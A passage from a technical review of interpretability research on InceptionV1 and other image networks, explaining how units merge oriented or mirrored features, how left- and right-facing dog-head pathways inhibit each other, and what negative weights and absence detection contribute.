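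Real complex cells are less regular, and many respond noticeably more to some stripe positions than to others, according to the experiments that Lian and colleagues review. Neuroscientists often measure this with the ratio F1/F0, where F0 is the average response to drifting stripes and F1 is the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle. They classify a cell as complex if its ratio is below 1. In the idealized model, one filter has a ratio of about 1.57, but the opposite pair has a ratio of zero because its response rises and falls twice per cycle, which F1 does not measure. A low ratio is therefore good evidence that a cell ignores polarity, but weaker evidence that it ignores position.

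Other cells' activity also affects a complex cell's response. Tanaka and Nakamura (2013), in *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons*, note that stripes at right angles to the cell's preferred orientation can suppress its response, which a plain sum of similar simple cells would not explain. They trained the second layer of their model to maximize the information in the network's output. Its units learned equal weights from two first-layer units with opposite signs, the same wiring as in the absolute-value example. The model contained both members of each opposite pair from the start, so training only had to match them.

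InceptionV1 learned from labelled photographs, a very different kind of training, which suggests that the wiring is useful for more than one purpose. But its complex Gabors sometimes share a neuron with other features. The Distill researchers could not categorize channel 44 of conv2d1. Gorton later applied a sparse autoencoder to the layer and found that this neuron contributes to several features, including complex Gabors, colour contrasts and brightness gradients in various directions.

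### From colour borders to coloured patches

Networks can merge rotated copies of a detector as well as opposite ones. Olah and colleagues show several colour-contrast detectors for green and purple feeding two centre-surround units, one for green surrounded by purple and one for purple surrounded by green.

The weights follow from the geometry. On the right-hand edge of a green patch, green lies to the left and purple to the right. A detector for this contrast therefore excites the green-centre unit from positions to the right of the centre. On the left-hand edge the colours should be swapped, so the same detector inhibits the unit there. For a contrast detector at another angle, the pattern of weights rotates to match. The purple-centre unit can use the same inputs with the signs reversed, because rotating a green-purple border by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping its colours.

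In a related circuit, the network builds oriented detectors and then merges them almost immediately. It combines a general colour signal and a black-and-white signal, neither strongly oriented, into detectors for borders between colour and black-and-white regions. Many of these detectors then feed units that respond to a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse.

The ReLU between the two steps gives each border detector its own threshold, so weak evidence for a border drops out before the merger. Without the ReLU, the two steps would collapse into a single filter with a centre and a surround, which the network could have learned directly. The border detectors may also be useful elsewhere. Colour-contrast detectors, for example, also feed line detectors. Contrasts of every hue excite a line detector if the colour changes across the line and inhibit it if the colour changes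 along the line. A single circuit can therefore discard variation in hue while preserving orientation.

### From lines and curves to circles

The earliest circle detectors take input from line-like complex Gabors. Lines perpendicular to the radius from the centre of the window excite a small circle detector. Lines along the radius excite another unit, which therefore responds to lines diverging from a point. Both units use the same inputs but differ in the positions at which each orientation excites them. Because those inputs largely ignore polarity, the circle detector can respond to both a dark ring on a light background and a light ring on a dark one.

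Later layers repeat the construction with curves. A circle has an arch at the top and a bowl at the bottom. Swapping these, and swapping the left and right sides, gives a figure whose four curves bulge towards the centre. The researchers call detectors of this figure "evolutes". Curves from conv2d2 form a small circle in mixed3a, curves from mixed3a form a medium-sized evolute in mixed3b, and curves from mixed3b form a large circle and a large evolute in mixed4a. The same arrangement of weights recurs at several scales, although the network learned each instance separately.

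### Why the weights are transposed

Olah and colleagues observe that the weights from colour contrasts to centre-surround units have the same pattern as those that create high-low frequency detectors, but transposed, with rows and columns swapped. In the table of curve weights above, each row belonged to an earlier neuron and each column to a later one. A texture signal that feeds four rotated detectors fills one row with four grids, each a rotated version of the last, whereas four rotated detectors that feed one centre-surround unit fill one column with such grids.

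Both cases follow from the symmetry equation for rotated families,

W(a→b)(d) = W(T(a)→T(b))(R·d).

The high-low frequency detectors are the case in which T(a) = a and the grid turns with the later neuron. If the later feature is the one without orientation, then T(b) = b, and the grid turns with the earlier neuron:

W(a→b)(d) = W(T(a)→b)(R·d).

The last equation makes the later neuron invariant to rotation. When the image rotates, activity in neuron a at position d moves to neuron T(a) at position R·d, where the weight is the same. The later neuron therefore adds up the same products in a different order and gets the same total. If position is ignored and all the weights are 1, the four activations from the earlier curve example, (1, 0.4, 0, 0.4), add up to 1.8. After a quarter turn they become (0.4, 1, 0.4, 0), which also add up to 1.8.

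The second circuit mirrors the first but does not undo it, since nobody could recover the curve's orientation from the number 1.8. The two circuits are similar in layout but connect different features, and the researchers compared them by eye.

### Any of the parts, or all of them

A sum that ignores position would respond to any curve in the window, making it far less specific than a circle detector. A simplified circle detector has four places, at the top, right, bottom and left. In each place, the arc that belongs to a circle adds 1 and the opposite arc subtracts 0.5. A cruder detector adds 1 for every arc, wherever it is.

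| Image | Sum with places | Sum without places |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4 | 4 |
| Evolute | −2 | 4 |
| One arc in its proper place | 1 | 1 |

A detector can distinguish a circle from an evolute only if it registers where each curve lies. InceptionV1 has separate units for the two shapes, so it must preserve the arrangement of the curves. Olah and colleagues similarly contrast detecting a dog head from correctly arranged parts with a cruder method, in which a network could detect it from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The complex Gabors of conv2d1 have no arrangement to preserve at this step, because each of the layer's filters covers a single position and has one weight per input.

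The word "union" may not fit every unit in the table. A complex Gabor can respond when any one of its inputs fires, which fits the definition of a union over cases, but a circle detector combines parts that should appear together. Which of the two a unit does depends partly on the constant b in its formula. With b = 0, a single arc makes the simplified circle detector fire. With b = −3, the detector outputs 1 for the full circle and 0 for the single arc. The diagrams show the weights but not b, so we can't tell from them alone which of the two a unit does. The shape detectors in conv2d2 fall in between, since they still fire moderately for incomplete shapes.

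### What merging discards

Every merger makes some different images look alike to the later unit.

| Merged unit | Its activation still depends on | Its activation no longer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Gabor | Orientation and approximate position of an edge | Which side is dark, and the exact position |
| Colour centre-surround | Which hue is inside and which outside | Which side a partial border is on |
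| Line detector, through its colour inputs | Orientation of the line | Which hues meet there, and on which sides |
| Small circle or diverging lines | Arrangement of lines around a centre | Which part of an incomplete figure is present |
| Larger circle or evolute | Whether curves bulge outward or inward | Which of the curves is missing from an incomplete figure |

These losses are approximate because the weights are only roughly symmetric. Gorton's group crosscoder can be used to check some of them. Her line feature matched itself after a 180-degree rotation, which swaps the two sides of an edge, so it cannot indicate which side is dark. A perfectly invariant circle feature should look the same after every rotation, but she analysed only curves and a line this way.

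How much the lost information matters depends on the task. In Quaia and Krauzlis's model of the visual cortex, merging the four phases reduced 7,088 outputs to 1,772. A simple classifier using either set could distinguish faces from other images with over 80% accuracy in realistic conditions. Shang and colleagues found a clearer loss of accuracy when they replaced every ReLU in a network with an absolute value, which discards polarity throughout. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average error rate was 37.2%, compared with 36.2% for a network that kept both signs and had half as many parameters. InceptionV1 discards polarity in some units but keeps it in others, such as the brightness-gradient detectors in its early layers, which respond to light on one side and dark on the other.

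## Dog heads: left-facing and right-facing pathways joined in one detector

Complex Gabor units merge opposite edges in a single step near the start of the network. Olah and colleagues found a longer version of the pattern in the part of InceptionV1 that recognizes dogs. One chain of units detects heads that face left, another detects heads that face right, and both feed into units that respond to either direction. The phrase "unioning over cases" comes from their description of this circuit.

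"Pose-invariant" seems too broad a name for the final units, because the circuit described handles two directions, left and right. It does not establish that the units also detect heads that are tilted, looking up or upside down.

### Two mirrored pathways

The circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. In the first three, the units in the left-facing pathway have counterparts in the right-facing one. Both pathways detect parts of heads, then whole heads and heads attached to necks. In the fourth layer, the pathways join in units that respond to either direction.

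The weights have the same kind of symmetry as those of the curve detectors, with a reflection in place of a rotation. Let M(a) be the neuron that detects the mirror image of what a detects, and let x and y be the horizontal and vertical offsets in a weight grid. Then

W(a→b)(x, y) ≈ W(M(a)→M(b))(−x, y).

Mirroring an image twice restores the original, so a family of mirrored features has only two members. Such pairs are common in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues report that rotated copies become less prominent. This is presumably because dogs in the training photographs face left about as often as right but are seldom upside down.

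Another example is a pair of units for a person beside an animal. One unit detects a person on the left and an animal on the right, and the other detects the reverse. Human detectors excite each unit on the side where the person should be and inhibit it on the other side. Other detectors, mainly for dogs, do the opposite. These inputs don't face left or right, and the two units differ only in where their weights are positive and negative. In the dog-head circuit, the inputs themselves also face left or right.

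We have to know what a union's inputs detect to tell whether the merged cases belong together, because the wiring is not enough to determine this. Olah and colleagues call any feature that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", including both the pose-invariant dog head and the polysemantic neuron for cats and cars. Left-facing and right-facing dog heads are two views of one kind of object, while a cat's face and the front of a car are not.

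### Inhibition from one layer to the next

The two pathways inhibit each other at each step through negative weights from one layer to the next. A left-facing head unit inhibits the right-facing unit in the next layer, and a right-facing unit inhibits the left-facing unit in the next layer. The network computes each layer's channels only from the layer before, so units in the same layer cannot inhibit each other directly. Both units of a pair can therefore fire at once, and any suppression appears one layer later.

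A small invented model shows what this does. Let L and R be the activations of the left-facing and right-facing units in one layer, and l and r those of their successors:

l = ReLU(L − kR)

r = ReLU(R − kL)

Here k is the strength of the inhibition relative to the excitation, between 0 and 1. As long as neither sum is negative, subtracting and adding the two lines gives

l − r = (1 + k)(L − R)

l + r = (1 − k)(L + R).

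The difference between the pathways' activations grows while their total shrinks. Suppose k = 0.5 and a head facing slightly to the left activates the left-facing pathway by 1 and the right-facing pathway by 0.8.

| | Left-facing | Right-facing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting layer | 1 | 0.8 |
| One layer later | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Two layers later | 0.45 | 0 |

The left-facing pathway was only slightly more active at first. After two steps, it is the only one still active, but its signal is weaker. Olah and colleagues describe this as sharpening the contrast between the pathways. Later weights can restore the signal's strength by scaling up 0.45, but they can't recover how active the right-facing pathway was before the ReLU set it to zero.

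### When both pathways fire

The same model explains a remark in *Zoom In* that the circuit has "some XOR like properties". "A XOR B", the exclusive or, is true if exactly one of A and B is true, whereas "A or B" is also true if both are. Suppose the final unit adds the two pathways, so its output is l + r. With a left-facing head alone, L = 1 and R = 0, so l = 1, r = 0 and the output is 1. A right-facing head alone gives the same output. If both pathways start at 1, each falls to 1 − k and the output is 2(1 − k).

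| Inhibition k | One head | Both together | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Adds up the heads |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Like "or" |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Like XOR |

Without inhibition, the unit responds more strongly to two heads than to one. With k = 0.5, it responds equally to one head and two, and with k = 1, two heads cancel completely. The output at k = 1 is always |L − R|, the same formula as for the boundary detector and the opposite edge filters, except that both inputs come from high-level detectors. When k is between 0.5 and 1, two heads produce a weaker response than one but don't cancel completely, so "XOR-like" is a better description than "XOR".

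The real circuit inhibits more than once, so each weight can be smaller. After two rounds with the same k, the response to both heads is 2(1 − k)². For k = 0.3 this is 0.98, slightly less than the response to a single head.

The left-facing and right-facing pathways can cancel each other only when both are active at roughly the same place, because the weights only connect positions within a filter's window. Two dogs that face each other from opposite edges of a photograph are too far apart. In mixed4a to mixed4c, neighbouring grid positions are 16 pixels apart, so the outermost positions of a 5×5 window are 64 pixels apart in an image 224 pixels wide. Two overlapping heads, a mass of fur with scattered eyes and noses, or a dog that faces the camera might strongly activate both pathways at the same place.

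A reduced response could be useful for the first two, since one head cannot face in two directions, but it could be a handicap for the third unless other units deal with frontal views. In *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) built Perturber, a tool that renders a 3D model, feeds the picture to InceptionV1 and shows the activations as the user changes the scene. When they reduced a dog to a silhouette and turned it, the network's predictions were unstable, especially when the dog directly faced the camera.

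This result would be expected if frontal heads made the two pathways inhibit each other, but a simpler explanation is that a silhouette seen from the front lacks the outline of the snout. A version of the network trained further on photographs repainted in various artistic styles reliably identified the silhouette as a white wolf. Sietzen and colleagues attribute this to a more stable representation of frontal dog heads, and they did not examine inhibition between left-facing and right-facing units.

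### Where the head has to be

The model described so far ignores position, but each connection in the circuit is a grid of weights that shows where each part should appear. The "head with neck" units respond to a head only on the correct side of the neck. For an animal facing left, the head should be to the left of the neck, and the weights from the left-facing head detector are positive there. The right-facing unit is the mirror image. A dog looking back over its shoulder would fit neither unit well, because its head faces left but lies to the right of its neck, or the reverse.

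The last step also depends on position. The final unit responds to both left-facing and right-facing heads, but the regions where they excite it extend from the centre in different directions. Olah and colleagues later pointed out the same symmetry in the weights into the final unit, which flip from one head orientation to the other, just as the weights into a colour centre-surround unit rotate from one contrast detector to the next.

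The flip makes the snouts meet at one point. To illustrate, we can take a single row of a weight grid with invented numbers and assume that a head's snout lies one position in front of its centre.

| Position of the head's centre | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from left-facing head | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight from right-facing head | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A left-facing head excites the unit most when the head is centred at +1, and a right-facing head does so when it is centred at −1. Both positions put the snout at 0, so the unit responds most strongly at the snout whichever way the head faces. If both rows had their largest weight at 0, the response would peak at the centre of the head, with the snout to the left or right depending on the pose.

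The final unit is invariant in strength but not in position. Mirroring the whole photograph moves the dog to the other side of the image, and the peak in the unit's activation moves with it. The peak's height and its place relative to the snout stay the same.

### The simpler solution: a jumble of parts

A network can recognize dogs from both sides without separate pathways. Mirroring a head rearranges its parts without adding or removing any, so the cruder detector mentioned earlier, which accepts eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, would respond equally to both directions. Olah and colleagues say the network could easily have done this, and they were somewhat surprised that training found the more elaborate solution.

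A detector that ignores how parts are arranged is less specific than a union of two strict profile detectors, one for each direction. Suppose a head in profile consists of a snout, an eye and an ear, in that order. These parts can appear in six orders. The detector that ignores arrangement accepts all six, while the union accepts only snout–eye–ear and ear–eye–snout.

Ordinary photographs don't distinguish the two designs well, because nearly all the dog heads in them are intact. Telling the designs apart requires images in which the parts are present but arranged wrongly.

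| Input | Jumbled-parts detector | Union of left and right |
|---|---|---|
| Intact head or its mirror image | Fires | Fires |
| Head cut into pieces and rearranged | Fires about as strongly | Fires weakly or not at all |
| Left-facing head with a right-facing snout | Fires about as strongly | Fires less, since the parts support opposite pathways |
| Head with its neck on the wrong side | Unaffected by the error | Loses the contribution of the "head with neck" units |
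| Two opposite heads in the same place | Fires more than for one head | Fires less than for one head if inhibition is strong |

Sietzen and colleagues tested an input similar to the second of these. They divided a picture of their 3D dog into a grid of patches, shuffled the patches and measured the response of a mixed4b neuron that fires strongly for dog faces looking left. The neuron still responded to patches that contained parts of the face, and to some textured parts of the body. It responded especially strongly to high-contrast texture around the mouth, but did not respond to patches with ears.

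This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the circuit, because a detector of left-facing heads should need more than a mouth. However, the evidence is limited. Sietzen and colleagues picked the neuron by hand and showed its responses as coloured maps for a single scene, so it is hard to judge how much shuffling weakened the response. A patch in a 3×3 grid is about 75 pixels wide and can contain a large part of a face, but in an 8×8 grid it is 28 pixels wide, which makes the neuron's response harder to explain by an intact head.

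Shuffling also preserves the orientation of each patch, so a mouth that points left still points left after it has moved to another corner of the picture. The neuron could therefore ignore much of the head's overall arrangement and still distinguish left from right by the details of the muzzle. The real units may well lie between the two designs, with a separate pathway for each direction that only loosely constrains how the parts of the head are arranged.

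The network as a whole relies heavily on texture. In the same experiment, it continued to predict a dog breed with grids of up to 7×7 patches. When Sietzen and colleagues gradually changed the dog's shape into a cat's, the network did not switch to a cat breed, but it did when they changed the texture. Removing the texture changed the prediction to "piggy bank" and weakened two neurons associated with dogs. These results suggest that the network often does not need a correct head to predict a dog. They do not show that the head circuit ignores arrangement, because the final prediction also draws on fur detectors and hundreds of other channels.

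### The evidence for the circuit

Olah and colleagues support their interpretation of the pose-invariant unit with its feature visualization and with photographs that activate it. The visualization has a geometry that no real dog could have, but they consider it very informative about what activates the unit. Together, the visualization and the photographs are good evidence that the unit responds to dog heads.

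The evidence for how the unit recognizes dog heads is weaker. A picture with impossible geometry could come from a unit that accepts two poses or from one that tolerates parts in the wrong places. The photographs show that heads facing both ways activate the unit, but either design would produce that result.

They also proposed using a 3D model to generate dog heads at different angles. Plotting activation against angle would show whether the supposedly left-facing and right-facing units prefer opposite directions, and whether the final unit responds less when the head faces the camera. Perturber has most of the features this requires, since it can rotate a dog in InceptionV1's input image and display chosen neurons. But Sietzen and colleagues used it to study robustness. Their numerical test of rotation covered seven angles from −70° to 70°, but it used ResNet50 instead of InceptionV1 and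 measured changes in the predicted classes rather than in individual head detectors.

The weights provide the best evidence that the two pathways exist in the network and were not invented by the people naming its neurons. A detector that responded only to jumbled parts would treat a left-facing head the same way on either side. The regions that extend in opposite directions, and the flip between them, show that the final unit responds to both the direction of a head and its position.

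The negative weights between the pathways are weaker evidence of inhibition in the running network, because the published grids ignore the bottleneck's ReLU. A left-facing head inhibits nothing if it acts by lowering a bottleneck channel that is already at zero, even though the expanded weight is negative. Finding out how often this happens would require measuring the activations.

### Routes around the two pathways

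In a footnote, Olah and colleagues concede that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors more directly, without passing through the left-facing and right-facing pathways. These routes must still run through other units in the same layers, such as detectors of snouts or fur that have no preferred direction, because each module of InceptionV1 receives input only from the one before.

How much the concession matters depends on how strong these routes are. In the invented model, let the parts of each head add d in total to the final unit, however they are arranged. One head then gives 1 + d, two heads in the same place give 2(1 − k) + 2d, and a scrambled head that activates neither pathway gives d. The table uses k = 0.8.

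| Input | d = 0.1 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Both heads together | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| One scrambled head | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The unit behaves almost exactly as we would expect from the circuit diagram when the direct routes are weak, but when they are strong, it responds more to two heads than to one and almost half as much to a scrambled head as to an intact one. The XOR-like behaviour disappears when d exceeds 2k − 1, which is 0.6 here. The weights between the pathways are identical in the two columns, so we can't use a diagram that leaves out the direct routes to determine which column describes the real unit.

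This is a general difficulty with hand-drawn circuits. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies the choice of connections in the Distill diagrams and how much of a feature's activation remains without the others. They propose measuring this by scoring every weight grid in the network, deleting the grids with the lowest scores and checking how closely the feature's activations still follow the original ones.

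One of their scores multiplies the output a of a grid at each position by the rate at which the target feature f changes with that output, and averages the size of the result:

score = average of | a · ∂f/∂a |.

This estimates how much the feature would change if the grid's contribution were removed. Hamblin and colleagues tested such scores on 60 randomly chosen channels in each of several networks, including an Inception model, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Pruning by scores based on these rates of change preserved the features better than pruning by the size of the weights alone, so a large weight is an imperfect guide to importance. However, their comparison concerned automatic pruning of whole networks, and the Distill researchers also used their knowledge of what the neurons detect.

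Their method can also find the connections responsible for a feature's response to particular images, and they used it to separate the different meanings of polysemantic features. Applying it to the pose-invariant dog head detector would be a good test of the union. If the circuit is as Olah and colleagues describe it, the responses to photographs of left-facing and right-facing heads should depend on largely different connections, related by a reflection. If the direct routes produce most of the response, both should depend on the same connections.

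### Intervening in the circuit

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues promised a later article that would analyse the circuit in depth and test their theory by editing the weights. The Distill series did not include one. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, published that December, discussed the final merger only briefly, as one of many examples of symmetric weights.

However, Olah reported in his talk on the project that removing the right-facing "head with neck" detector made the network misclassify animals that face right. This is the most direct evidence that the right-facing pathway affects the network's answers. It also suggests that the direct routes could not fully compensate for the loss. But the slide gives no error rates or comparison with animals that face left, so it is unclear how large the effect was or whether it was limited to animals that face right.

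Removing a detector shows that the network uses one of the pathways, but it doesn't show that the pathways inhibit each other or how they merge. Editing particular weights could test both. Setting the negative weights between the pathways to zero should barely change the response to a clear profile, but it should strengthen the response to two opposite heads in the same place. In the model with k = 0.5 and no direct routes, the response to the two heads would rise from 1 to 2. Swapping the two grids at the final merger should move the peak of the response from the snout to a point behind the head. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.

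In the closest later work, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels, with 32 active at a time. In mixed4b, one feature was for animals facing left and another for animals facing right. Both led to a single feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which led to features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

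The result resembles the union and occurs in the correct pair of layers, and it comes from a method that doesn't depend on single neurons having clear meanings. The connections are less certain than the features. To trace them, Bozoukov removed the activations of all channels at the grid position most closely related to a feature and looked for the position in the next layer that changed the most. This removes everything the network has detected at that position, including fur, eyes and background, so the change may have little to do with which way the animal faces. The procedure also doesn't separate excitation from inhibition. Bozoukov describes the merged feature in one place as detecting animal faces and in another as detecting animals near the bottom of the image, which would be a different kind of union.

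The weights would allow a more specific check. *Zoom In* defines the connection between two features that are spread over several neurons as the weight matrix between their layers, multiplied on each side by one feature's vector. With Bozoukov's vectors, one could calculate whether the left-facing feature in one layer has a negative connection to a right-facing feature in the next, though the usual caution about the bottleneck applies.

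There should be such features to test, because mixed4c, the layer that contains the merged head detectors, still carries some information about which way an animal is facing. Bozoukov found features there for animals facing a particular way and likened their relation to those in mixed4b to copying. Bozoukov also found more general animal features in mixed4c, so later units can use either kind.

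## Negative weights: how detectors are kept from firing on the wrong input

The two dog-head pathways inhibit each other, and so do curve detectors for opposite orientations. Such inhibitory connections are very common. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found that slightly more than half of the weights were negative in every ImageNet network they examined. They also point out that it is not obvious why training should produce so many negative weights, since the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. A unit whose inputs add up to −5 has the same output as one whose inputs add up to 0.

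A negative weight matters when something else excites the unit at the same time. A banana detector that responds to curved yellow shapes might also fire for a duck's bill. A negative weight from a feature found in ducks but not bananas would prevent this. The same weight has no effect on a photograph of a bare wall, because nothing there excites the detector.

The rule by which networks learn points the same way. If z is the unit's sum for a training image, a its output and x_c the activation of input channel c, then the image changes the weight from c in proportion to

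x_c · ∂L/∂a · [z > 0],

where L is the network's error and the last factor is 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it doesn't. An image can therefore make the weight more negative only if the channel is active while the unit is firing. Once the unit stays silent for ducks, duck pictures no longer change its weights.

*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) proves that networks without negative weights can't approximate every function if their activation function never decreases, as with the ReLU. Raising an input to such a network can never lower its output. To compute XOR, however, the output has to drop from 1 to 0 when the first input is already on and the second is switched on.

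Negative weights can exclude a competitor, such as the duck. They can also let a unit detect that something is absent, or cancel excitation that reaches a unit only because the network stores several features in the same neurons.

### Images that excite and inhibit at once

To find images in which inhibition matters, Hamblin and colleagues split a unit's input into a positive and a negative part. Let f be the unit's value before its ReLU and h_i the activations in an earlier layer. The attribution of h_i is the product used in the pruning score described earlier, with its sign kept:

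S_i = h_i · ∂f/∂h_i.

If f is a plain weighted sum, each attribution is the weight times the activation. E⁺ is the sum of the positive attributions, E⁻ is the total size of the negative ones, and f ≈ E⁺ − E⁻.

An attribution describes one image, unlike the expanded weights in the Distill diagrams. If a bottleneck channel is at zero for that image, the rate of change through it is also zero, so the connection contributes nothing to the attribution.

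Hamblin and colleagues checked the approximation on 20 randomly chosen class scores, using all the ImageNet validation images. The scores correlated almost perfectly with the summed attributions in most hidden layers. The correlation was much weaker when they traced the scores back to pixels, or through batch normalization, a step in many newer networks that rescales activations.

An image is maximally tense when E⁺ and E⁻ are both large. Some invented numbers for a curve detector show why these images are the informative ones.

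| Image | E⁺ | E⁻ | Output | Output without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred arc | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Opposite arc | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Plain patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both arcs | 5 | 5.2 | 0 | 5 |

The opposite arc gives the most negative sum, but removing the negative weights would hardly change the unit's response to that arc. The negative weights make a large difference only when both arcs are present.

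### The curve detector mixed3b:379

Hamblin and colleagues applied this to 3b:379, the curve detector for which Cammarata had sorted more than 800 images by hand. They computed E⁺ and E⁻ for the validation images and plotted one against the other. Curves in the preferred orientation had a large E⁺, curves facing the opposite way had a large E⁻, and uniform patches of colour had almost none of either.

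The tense images were of two kinds. In some, a curve in the preferred orientation excited the unit from its usual place, while a curve elsewhere in the image inhibited it. These are easy to understand. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same position through different channels. A heat map helps little with these images because it marks the same spot as the reason for firing and the reason for not firing.

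The researchers therefore generated pictures of the two influences. They took the positive attributions for a tense image and optimized a new image until it produced a similar pattern of activations in the earlier layer, then did the same with the negative attributions. As a check, they made both kinds of picture for 20 random units in each of five layers. The pictures made from positive attributions excited the units, and those made from negative attributions inhibited them.

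An "attribution atlas" arranges thousands of images by why they excite or inhibit a unit. In the atlas for unit 9 of mixed3b, the negative weights have a visible effect where coarse, low-frequency patterns occur together with things that excite the unit. There the unit still fires, but only moderately, so inhibition can reduce a response as well as prevent it. The single image that inhibits the unit most also contains coarse patterns, but on its own it might suggest that the negative weights exist to produce large negative values for such patterns.

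### Guessing what inhibits a unit

In the first layer, the image that most inhibits a filter is roughly the one that most excites it with the colours reversed, for the same reason as with the opposite Gabor filters. For example, a filter excited by orange above black is inhibited by black above orange. This isn't guaranteed for deeper units, because their inputs are activations that can't be negative, so no image can reverse them all.

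Hamblin and colleagues tested whether people can see the relationship between the images that excite a feature and those that inhibit it. They showed 48 participants six images that strongly excited a feature, followed by nine new ones: another strongly exciting image, the most inhibiting image and seven distractors. Participants had to pick the exciting image first and then the inhibiting one, and they learned the correct answers after each trial. The experiment covered 15 features from each of the layers conv2d0, mixed4a and mixed5a.

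People identified the exciting image well in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in conv2d0 than in the two later layers.

The features were directions the researchers found by clustering activations, so the result may not hold for single neurons. The most inhibiting images for the curve detector in mixed3b do look like opposites, even though it is not an early filter. The experiment also does not show that inhibition in later layers is arbitrary. It used the most inhibiting images, and training puts little pressure on those to have a recognizable form, because the unit's output is already zero.

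### Detecting that something is missing

Whereas the early colour-contrast detectors compare two hues, some units in mixed3a compare colour with the absence of colour. One of them detects black-and-white regions, and almost all of its large weights are negative. The Distill researchers describe it as computing roughly

NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …).

A simple detector for the absence of colour is a = ReLU(b − 4c₁ − 4c₂ − …), where the c's are the activations of colour detectors. With b = 1, the unit outputs 1 when no colour is present and 0 once any colour detector reaches 0.25. As in a union over cases, several detectors feed one unit, but here their weights are negative, so any of them can switch it off.

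The unit still needs some excitation when there is no colour. Here the constant b provides it, but positive inputs from other detectors would also work, and we can't tell from the published diagram of weights which the real unit uses. If it uses the constant, a search for tense images would miss the role of inhibition. E⁺ counts only activations, so a brightly coloured patch would have a large E⁻ and almost no E⁺. An image on which the negative weights are redundant can have the same values, but on the coloured patch the unit would fire without those weights.

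*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) treats absence detection as a general property of image networks. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. This broad definition also covers a curve detector that fires less when an opposite curve appears. The black-and-white unit is a purer case of absence detection, because its firing indicates mainly that something isn't there.

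The first experiment trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The "no green" output learned a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responded to green, although inhibition had not been built into the network. The other pixels excited this output, but a single green pixel was enough to outweigh them.

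For ImageNet networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most excited each channel in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48×48 patch into a random corner of each image. The patch was either random or one of those that most inhibited the channel. The table gives average activations.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Inhibiting patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
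| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The inhibiting patches had a statistically significant effect in all 512 channels of VGG19 and in 2,036 of ResNet-50's 2,048. In a Vision Transformer, they affected 615 of 768 neurons.

These figures probably overstate how much inhibition affects later layers. With larger patches, the average for VGG19 fell to −0.38, which would be impossible after a ReLU, so the averages must include negative values that VGG19 then discards. A very negative value in the corner with the patch can pull down the average even if the channel responds to the rest of the image as before. This is less of a problem for ResNet-50, which adds an earlier activation to the measured value before applying the ReLU, so a negative value can still offset that activation.

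Hesse and colleagues showed that the absence of a feature can affect a network's answers. They made a training set of skin lesion photographs in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalizes the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The corrected network recognized 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% when the researchers added one. It had apparently learned to treat the missing patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers penalized that as well, the 17% rose to 43%.

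### Which competitors a unit inhibits

The competitors that inhibit a detector change with depth in the network. In the hue circuit described earlier, slightly different hues inhibit each colour detector. Olah and colleagues report that later layers follow this pattern, whereas in early layers the inhibition comes from very different hues.

Olah and colleagues explain that the later layers can already distinguish very different colours. If an early red unit still fires a little for green, the next layer can improve on it by subtracting green. Once green no longer excites the red pathway, a negative weight from green has nothing to cancel, and orange is the more likely source of mistakes. We would also expect this from the learning rule above. However, Olah and colleagues didn't count how many units follow the pattern.

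Hesse and colleagues also found that channels in the last layers of ResNet-50 that were important for one class often responded negatively to closely related classes. For example, a channel that helped identify Border Collies was inhibited by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The examples are persuasive but selective, because the researchers chose three of eight candidate patches by hand for each picture.

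There is a loose parallel in the brain. Rowekamp and Sharpee (2025), in *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages*, fitted two-stage models to recordings from the visual areas V1, V2 and V4 of macaques. In the first stage, which describes small parts of the image, the suppressing feature tended to be at right angles to the exciting one. In the second stage, which combines these parts, the two had similar orientations, so they must have differed in something else, such as the direction of motion. But both stages model a single neuron's response, so they don't correspond to successive layers of a network in any simple way.

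Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculated how much each channel of ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the predicted class at each position. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too, but this link weakened in later layers. They suggest that edges and textures are so strongly correlated across an image that early channels have to subtract some of what they add. These results don't show where the negative weights are, because a channel can raise a class score through a negative weight if it inhibits a unit that counts against the class.

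### Cancelling interference

Sometimes a unit receives excitation from a feature that has nothing to do with it, because the two share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* contains a worked example in a small network trained to compute the absolute values of many inputs. An exact solution needs a pair of opposite neurons for each input, as with the edge filters. With fewer, some neurons have to serve two inputs. One such neuron computes

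h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

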